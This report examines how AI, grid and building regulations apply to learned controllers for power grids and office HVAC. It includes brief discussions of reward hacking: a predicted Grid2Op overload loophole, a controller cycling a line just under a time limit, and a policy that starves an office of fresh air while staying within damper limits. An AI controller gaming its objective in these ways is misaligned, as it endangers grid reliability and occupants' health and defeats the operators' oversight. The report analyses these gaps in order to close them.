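Under the Act, providers must identify foreseeable risks to health and safety, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds they chose beforehand. For a learned grid controller, a good list of risks would include ways to exploit the reward, such as the predicted loophole in Grid2Op's overload rule. The Act does not mention reward hacking, so an assessor who had never heard of it could miss such exploits.

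The system must record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. It must also be accurate enough for its purpose and cope with faults, with a backup if necessary. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs will distort later learning. A controller that trains on the results of its own commands faces this risk.

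The European Commission's *Article 14* sets rules on human oversight that are close to the safeguards Google and DeepMind used. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor it, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

These rules do not require a person to approve every command. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. A grid controller can therefore act alone, as long as somebody can supervise and stop it.

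One passage in the Act's introduction comes close to requiring a safety layer. It calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The introduction helps courts interpret the Act but does not create duties of its own.

For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body, and then registers the system with the national authorities. No official has to examine the policy before it starts. An authority can investigate later, and breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

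A policy that keeps learning may change enough to count as a different system and need a new assessment. Changes that the provider described in its first assessment do not require another, but an unplanned change that affects compliance does. For example, a provider might declare that weekly training will adjust the policy only within fixed command ranges, and repeat the assessment if it wanted to widen those ranges.

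### Duties that have not started yet

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation moved them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, a company that runs a learned grid controller does not have to meet any of these duties.

Controllers already in service on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A grid operator that switched on a learned controller in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply if it switched on the same controller a month later. The regulation does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

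The delay is partly due to a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow official *harmonised standards* are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. Providers have no harmonised standard yet for how accurate or robust a learned controller needs to be.

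An EU regulation from 2017 already requires transmission operators to keep the grid within its security limits, follow the N-1 rule, and train and certify their control-room staff. An operator whose software overloaded a line would be bound by these duties even before the AI Act takes effect.

### North American grid rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, these standards become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards do not cover most local distribution networks, which states regulate.

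These standards allow automatic control. For decades, programs have adjusted power station output every few seconds to balance supply and demand. Four of the standards are most relevant to a learned controller.

TOP-001 makes the transmission operator responsible for keeping its part of the grid reliable. The strictest limits protect against failures that could spread, and an operator may not exceed one of these continuously for longer than a set time of at most 30 minutes. The standard also requires the operator to act whenever it finds a limit exceeded, so deliberately repeating an overload would not comply. The time limit alone would leave the same gap as Grid2Op's overload rule, because a controller could exceed the limit for 25 minutes, drop below it briefly and start again.

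The NERC standard PER-003 requires the people who perform real-time reliability tasks in main control rooms to hold a NERC certificate. Software can't earn this certificate, and the standard has no equivalent test for it. A company could let a learned controller give commands, but would still need certified operators on duty and would remain responsible for the result.

PRC-012 comes closest to requiring approval for an automatic action. It covers *remedial action schemes*, which detect predetermined grid conditions and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator or rearranging lines. Before a new scheme starts, the owner must describe it to the regional reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it. The owner must resolve any reliability problems the coordinator finds.

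A learned controller that switches lines after an outage may fit this definition, but one that continually adjusts generators may not, because NERC excludes ordinary generator controls. It is also unclear whether conditions count as "predetermined" when a neural network decides which ones require action. If the standard does apply, changing how the scheme works requires another review, so this route would be impractical for a policy that retrains every week.

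CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard, requires companies to keep a record of the software on important control systems and to authorise changes to that software. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing anything in that record. A learned policy could have the same problem, because its behaviour depends on the neural network's weights, which could change while the operating system, program version and open network ports stayed the same.

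### What American agencies have published about AI

American agencies have published advice about AI in control rooms, but no standard for letting a learned controller run the grid. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the Department of Energy, focus on how AI could support reliability. In November 2024, NERC published a non-binding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations.

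The Department of Energy assessed the benefits and risks of AI for energy infrastructure in April 2024. It distinguished unintentional failures from attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI and tampering in the software supply chain. An unsafe shortcut would be an unintentional failure, and ordinary cybersecurity would do little to prevent it. The department has also commissioned technical work, including *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), but that report carries a disclaimer and gives grid operators no instructions.

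Grid operators describe a similarly limited role for the technology. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of real-time recommendations for its staff.

FERC's recent orders about AI concern the electricity AI uses. In July, the commission told NERC to write binding standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC submitted proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposed standards would govern a data centre as a customer of the grid, whether or not a learned controller ran its cooling.

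The most relevant advice comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partners in several other countries published joint principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. They advise owners to consider whether a task needs AI at all, test it before use, keep people responsible for safety decisions, and be able to run the equipment without it. They are particularly wary of letting large language models make safety decisions. The advice is not legally binding, but ignoring it might be hard to justify after an accident.

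### Britain and China

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In its May 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, asks companies to manage risks to safety, security, fairness and the environment. The guidance adds no legal duties; the binding limits are in licences and older regulations. For example, a controller may not raise the voltage supplied to ordinary homes above 253 volts, even to cut network losses.

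Energy suppliers need a licence, but an independent aggregator can pause thousands of heat pumps or car chargers without one. The Energy Act 2023 lets ministers require licences for companies that control household demand, and the government plans to do so, with Ofgem as the regulator. A bill introduced in November 2025 would separately put cybersecurity duties on companies that control at least 300 MW.

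One British rule already deals with many devices starting at once. Since June 2022, new home car chargers have had to delay the start of charging by a random time, normally up to ten minutes, unless the owner overrides the delay. If 1,000 chargers of 7 kW all respond to the same cheap hour, demand rises by about 0.7 MW a minute instead of jumping by 7 MW. The total still reaches 7 MW after ten minutes, so the rule gives the grid time to respond but does not remove a rebound peak.

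China has had binding regulations on grid dispatch since 1993. Lower dispatch centres must obey higher ones, and the staff on duty must be trained and certified. A mandatory national standard for grid security and stability, in force since July 2020, includes the N-1 rule. These rules make people and institutions responsible for dispatch and do not set a test for learned software. A government policy from September 2025 promotes AI in the energy industry, including on power grids, but this does not amount to permission to operate without staff.

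### Comfort, fresh air and hot water

Building standards from bodies such as ASHRAE mostly specify outcomes. They bind an owner only when a building code, contract or lease adopts them.

The usual method in ASHRAE's comfort standard, Standard 55, requires a predicted mean vote between −0.5 and +0.5, which keeps the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants at about 10% or less. When occupants can't control the temperature, the standard also limits its drift to 1.1 °C in 15 minutes, 2.2 °C in an hour and 3.3 °C in four hours. A controller that let an office warm by 4 °C during a four-hour demand response event would break the four-hour limit, even if the room stayed within a wide comfort band. None of the rewards described earlier includes a limit on temperature drift.

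Standard 62.1 sets minimum ventilation. For an office, the basic formula is

outdoor air = 2.5 litres per second × people + 0.3 litres per second × floor area in m²

An office of 400 m² with 20 people therefore needs 50 + 120 = 170 litres of fresh air per second. Under the assumptions of the earlier fresh-air example, indoor carbon dioxide then settles at about 1,070 parts per million, slightly above the limit of 1,000 that many researchers use. So a controller can meet the ventilation standard while exceeding a study's limit, or stay within that limit while failing the standard.

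Standard 188 covers *Legionella* in buildings with certain risks, such as cooling towers or hot-water systems that serve many homes. The owner must have a team and a written plan that sets control limits, how to check them and what to do when a measurement falls outside them. A learned controller would have to keep a hot-water tank within the plan's temperature limit, regardless of any saving from a cooler tank. A chiller controller that changes how the cooling towers run would also have to put the plan's limits ahead of savings.

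EU law also generally requires large non-residential buildings to have an automation system that logs energy use. Since May 2026, the rules have required these systems to be able to monitor indoor environmental quality as well. The rules currently apply to buildings with heating or air-conditioning systems rated above 290 kW, and the threshold is due to fall to 70 kW by the end of 2029. If someone checks the results, this monitoring could expose a controller that saves energy by letting the air get stale.

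### Controls that work without the policy

Energy codes specify what a control system must be able to do. ASHRAE's Standard 90.1, which many American codes adopt, generally requires a gap of at least 2.8 °C between the heating and cooling setpoints to keep heating and cooling from working against each other. California requires many commercial buildings to be able to raise their cooling setpoints by at least 4 °F (2.2 °C) in less critical areas when they receive a demand response signal. Authorised staff must be able to disable this function.

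These requirements apply equally to conventional and learned controllers. An energy code with such requirements can miss a problem, because a building passes if it can respond to a signal, no matter how uncomfortable its occupants become.

Product standards separate ordinary control from protection. IEC 60730, an international standard for automatic electrical controls, sorts their software into three classes. Class A software does not affect the safety of the equipment, Class B prevents unsafe operation, and Class C prevents special hazards such as an explosion. Manufacturers must take stricter measures against software faults in the higher classes.

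A learned policy that only sends setpoints can stay in the lowest class if a separate cut-out prevents the boiler from overheating. A policy that replaced the cut-out would be much harder to certify, because the manufacturer would have to show what a neural network does when its memory or a sensor fails. This is one good reason to keep the cut-out. But the cut-out covers only the boiler and its immediate hazards, so it would not detect a compressor that starts too often or a bedroom that gets too cold.

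### A utility and an office owner

Suppose two organisations in an EU country want to switch on learned controllers on 1 March 2028. A transmission operator that its government has designated as critical wants its controller to relieve overloaded lines by reconfiguring substations, without waiting for staff approval. The owner of a 400 m² office wants a controller to run the building's heating and ventilation. The table assumes that the Commission's final guidelines resemble the draft.

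| | Transmission operator | Office owner |
|---|---|---|
| Class under the AI Act | Probably high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| Check before starting | Provider's own assessment, then registration | No approval of the policy |
| Limits to respect | Line loading, voltage and N-1 | Temperature and fresh air, plus hot-water hygiene where relevant |
| Records | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Whatever the building code, lease or insurer requires |
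| Person in charge | Certified operator who can override and stop it | Building manager, by ordinary good practice |

The transmission operator's hardest task is to show that harmful commands are rare. If the provider chose a threshold of one harmful command in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 independent test commands with no harmful ones to be 95% confident of meeting it. A controller that rearranged the grid ten times a day would take more than eight years to issue that many. Nearly all the evidence would have to come from a simulator, so the provider would also need to show that the simulator accurately represented the real substations and protection equipment.

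Stopping a boiler usually makes it safe, but a grid has to keep running after someone presses the controller's stop button. The button could freeze the grid's connections and hand over to staff, but Malik's tests of a safety layer showed that doing nothing can leave a line overloaded. The operator would have to show that its staff could take over in time from a bad starting point, or that automatic protection would act first.

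If the operator started the controller in November 2027, the AI Act's duties would not yet apply, but the line limits and the N-1 rule would. In the United States, the controller might need a reliability coordinator's review but would not need an AI conformity assessment.

The office owner has less paperwork but can still get the limits wrong. Suppose the lease adopts ASHRAE 62.1, so the office needs 170 litres of outdoor air per second. The owner's engineer sets a minimum damper position of 20%. Assume for simplicity that the share of outdoor air equals the damper position. When the fan supplies 1,000 litres per second, the office gets 200 litres of outdoor air, which is enough. If the policy saves energy by slowing the fan to 600 litres per second, the office gets only 120, even though the damper stays within its permitted range.

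The owner should therefore set a minimum for the outdoor airflow itself and check it with a sensor. At the lower fan speed, the damper would have to open to at least 28%. The owner should also record the temperature of each room, not just the office average. Inspectors would not normally ask for these records before the controller started, but the owner would need them if a tenant complained.
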